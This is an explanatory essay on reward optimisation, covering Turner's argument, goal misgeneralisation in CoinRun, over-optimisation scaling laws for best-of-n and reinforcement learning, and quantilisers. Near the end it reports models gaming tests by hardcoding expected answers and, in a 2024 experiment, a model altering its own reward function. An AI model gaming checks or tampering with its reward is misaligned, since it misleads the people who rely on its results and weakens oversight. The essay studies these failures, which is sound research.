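Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that when agents are trained by policy gradients, reward determines how the weights change, but the policy need not represent reward when it chooses an action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up, but does not by itself give the robot the goal of getting the button pressed.

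Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing its task to finishing the task without getting reward. Developers select agents that earn a lot of reward, but this selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a clean floor when the task is cleaning. Theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that some algorithms will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the agent explores thoroughly, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

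*Shard theory*, which Turner helped to develop, describes an agent's values as a collection of learned tendencies, each active in situations like those where reward strengthened it. Millidge reads it as a theory of amortised agents and thinks it implicitly assumes that advanced AI will be more like today's model-free learners than like AlphaGo.

But Turner's agents can also plan. Turner imagines a robot that understands its reward button and foresees that pressing it would teach it to care about pressing and stop clearing up rubbish, so it leaves the button alone. The robot compares futures using a goal it has learned. Turner's claim is therefore mainly about which goal an agent has, while Millidge's is about how it computes its actions. A planner can be dangerous even if its goal is not reward. For example, a robot that searches for the fastest way to clear the floor might throw away things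 that people want to keep.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner accepts that it is the target for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI would need infinite computation, so Turner considers it irrelevant in practice. AlphaGo Zero is a more practical exception, because its search favours moves with a higher estimated chance of winning, and winning is its reward. Some of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish what the training algorithm optimises from what the trained policy pursues. Policy-gradient training favours weights that earn more reward, but the resulting policy may or may not pursue reward itself.

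### Running past the coin

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one experiment, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game of running and jumping past obstacles and enemies, and was rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

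"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the rewards did not favour the intended goal. The mistake became less common when the researchers also moved the coin in some training levels. Even then, the training signal may be weak. If the coin moves in 2% of levels, and half of those coins lie on the agent's route, an agent that always runs to the end loses only 1% of the available reward.

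This supports Millidge's third claim, since the agent failed by generalising wrongly. But it also shows that an agent can stay close to its past behaviour and still be unsafe. The agent ran to the right as it always had, when its developers would have wanted it to do something new. The experiment does not show whether the agent was planning, because a planner that had learned to value the end of the level would have made the same mistake.

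### Two ways to optimise an imperfect score

A reward model trained on people's judgements is only a *proxy* for what people want. Developers can optimise against it directly by *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. They can also amortise the optimisation by training the language model on the scores. A reader of Millidge's post suggested comparing how the two methods behave when the proxy is wrong.

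Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had made this comparison with models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the proxies and measured how the gold model scored the results.

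With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, which the researchers call *over-optimisation*. They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original one by the KL divergence between their answers. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that these curves fitted well:

> best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
>
> reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

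The constant α determines the early gain, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The table uses invented values to show the shapes of the curves, with α = 1 for best-of-n, α = 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and β = 0.25 for both.

| Distance d | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
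|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 | 1.01 |
| 8 | over 10^28 | −8 | 0.64 |

The second column uses the exact formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n. Doubling the number of samples therefore adds less than 0.7 to the divergence, and no program could ever reach the last row. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy the previous update produced, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

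This complicates Millidge's first claim. Best-of-n is a direct optimiser, but it can only choose among answers the original model generates, and it makes any answer at most n times more likely. Reinforcement learning produces a stored policy, yet it can move much further from the original model's behaviour. How far a system departs from that behaviour depends on where its candidates come from and how strongly it optimises, as well as on when it computes.

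Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results of a later test with 60,000. Larger proxy models gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping earlier, though this result might depend on the training settings. When the researchers compared best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal proxy scores instead of equal divergence, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

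Random errors in the proxy cannot easily explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer whose proxy score is 2 points above average then has an expected gold score 1 point above average. The expected gain is smaller than the proxy score suggests, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must follow some other pattern. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

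The researchers warn against extrapolating these curves to more capable systems. Their models could not deliberately manipulate the proxy, and a system able to do so might not follow the same laws. The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment also did not measure any errors in people's judgements.

### Later work on over-optimisation

Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers also favours answers that were scored too high by mistake. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, because the highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated the item's value. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that as n, the number of answers sampled, grows, the true reward under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. A developer who can measure true quality on some examples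 can therefore look for a single best n.

In one test, the proxy was wrong only about the 5% of answers it scored highest. Best-of-n picks one of these with probability 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40% for ten samples and 92% for 50. A softer rule usually picks a high-scoring answer, but not always the highest. From about 50 samples onwards, it achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Real reward models can go wrong with fewer samples. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which best-of-n got worse beyond 16 samples. The experiment used 25% label noise, which is about as much disagreement as researchers see among human judges.

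Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed that some loss is unavoidable whatever selection method a developer uses. They proved that, in the worst case, the average loss compared with a good policy is at least

> ¼ × √(C × ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the original model's answers. C measures *coverage*, and is larger when the original model rarely gives the good answers. If there is one good answer, which the model gives one time in 16, C is 16. With a typical error of 0.1, the loss can then be at least 0.1. If the model gives that answer only one time in 400, the loss can be at least 0.5.

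Best-of-n eventually does worse than this limit requires. The researchers designed a method of accepting or rejecting samples that avoids relying too heavily on high scores for rare answers. They proved that its performance does not fall as the number of samples grows, and found the same in experiments. Whether more search leads to over-optimisation therefore depends on how heavily the search relies on its score.

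The amount of human feedback sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled the task as choosing among answers whose quality is normally distributed, and proved that the gain in true reward is at most

> σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01 and M is 300,000, the logarithm is 8.7. Increasing K beyond 8.7 cannot raise the limit above 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 12%.

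Aouad and colleagues tested a law of this form with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The law closely fitted the results for both best-of-n and a method that shifts the whole distribution of answers towards higher proxy scores. This suggests that the information in the feedback limits how far a developer can safely optimise, whichever method they use.

### Choosing from the better part of a trusted distribution

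Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed a way to limit a direct optimiser even when nobody knows how its objective is wrong. A *quantiliser* chooses an action in three steps:

1. It starts from a distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a careful person might take.
2. It ranks these actions by their expected score.
3. It draws an action at random from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' relative probabilities.

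When q is 1, the agent imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser. In between, no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The agent's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under that distribution, whatever the harm is. If the probability of crossing the railway on a given evening is 1 in 1,000 under the trusted distribution, it is at most 1 in 100 for a quantiliser with q = 0.1, even if crossing scores highest on its objective.

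If the scores are normally distributed, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top hundredth averages 2.67. Moving from the top tenth to the top hundredth therefore raises the expected score by about 0.9 standard deviations, but makes the limit on harm ten times weaker. This is a poor trade if rare actions could be catastrophic.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent applies the method to each step separately. Over ten steps with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence could become up to 10^10 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Applying the method once to whole plans keeps the factor at ten, but the designers need a trusted distribution over whole plans. A quantiliser also cannot choose an action that has zero probability under the trusted distribution, however useful it would be.

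In Millidge's terms, a quantiliser is a direct optimiser, and an amortised policy could limit it, since developers would probably learn the trusted distribution from data. The quantiliser's safety would then depend on the policy's errors, which the search could make up to 1/q times as likely.

### Systems that store and search

Developers now combine the two kinds of optimisation much as Millidge expected. A leading language model is trained first on text that people wrote, then with reinforcement learning. It often reasons at length before it answers, and this reasoning can include a search written out in text. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that leading models are typically trained with reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, but that companies keep their methods private. Outside researchers therefore cannot isolate how optimising for reward affected the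 models' safety.

Training with reinforcement learning weakens the argument that a stored policy stays close to recorded human behaviour. It can strengthen solutions that no person wrote down, and long reasoning can find new ones when the model acts. The argument still has some force, because both processes start from what the model learned from people.

Developers can also add search outside the network. One reader of Millidge's post described a system in which a language model proposes a few general steps and a planner compares where they lead. If the planner had to choose among 1,000 detailed moves at each of three steps, it would have a billion sequences to compare, but with five proposals at each step it would have only 125. This reduction in computation gives developers a strong reason to build such systems. The reader worried that they would behave like direct optimisers, even though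 a stored policy had narrowed the options.

Current models exploit flaws in their rewards, for example by writing the expected answers to a software test into a program that is supposed to compute them. Turner distinguishes this from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, and argues that almost all observed cases only exploit flaws. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained a model on increasingly serious forms of cheating, and it then altered its own reward function in well under 1% of trials. Even so, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. The distinction helps researchers predict what a model will do next, but faked test results harm the people who rely on them in both cases.

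Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom* essays (2025) argue that we may learn little about the most dangerous future systems by studying language models. Byrnes thinks language models get most of their abilities and much of their humanlike behaviour from imitating human text. He expects them to be overtaken by a different kind of AI that works more like a brain. It would learn a world model from experience, plan with it, and keep learning. Its behaviour would no longer be based on imitation, so it would depend far more on the reward function. Byrnes expects such a system to pursue its goals ruthlessly unless researchers find a much better reward function than those they use now.

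One answer is that this kind of AI may never overtake language models. Before these essays appeared, Turner objected to a similar forecast by Millidge, arguing that direct optimisation had not worked at scale. Turner predicted that the most important systems would be language models with tools and supporting software. Long reasoning has since made language models better at planning, which gives developers less reason to replace them. A system can therefore also become a capable planner without losing what it learned from human text.

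A second answer is that people also plan with learned world models, and most of them do not pursue a single goal ruthlessly. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which nobody yet knows how to reproduce in a machine. People therefore show that a planner can be reasonably safe, but not that developers know how to build one. The good behaviour of today's language models cannot settle the question, because Byrnes's prediction is about systems that would learn differently.
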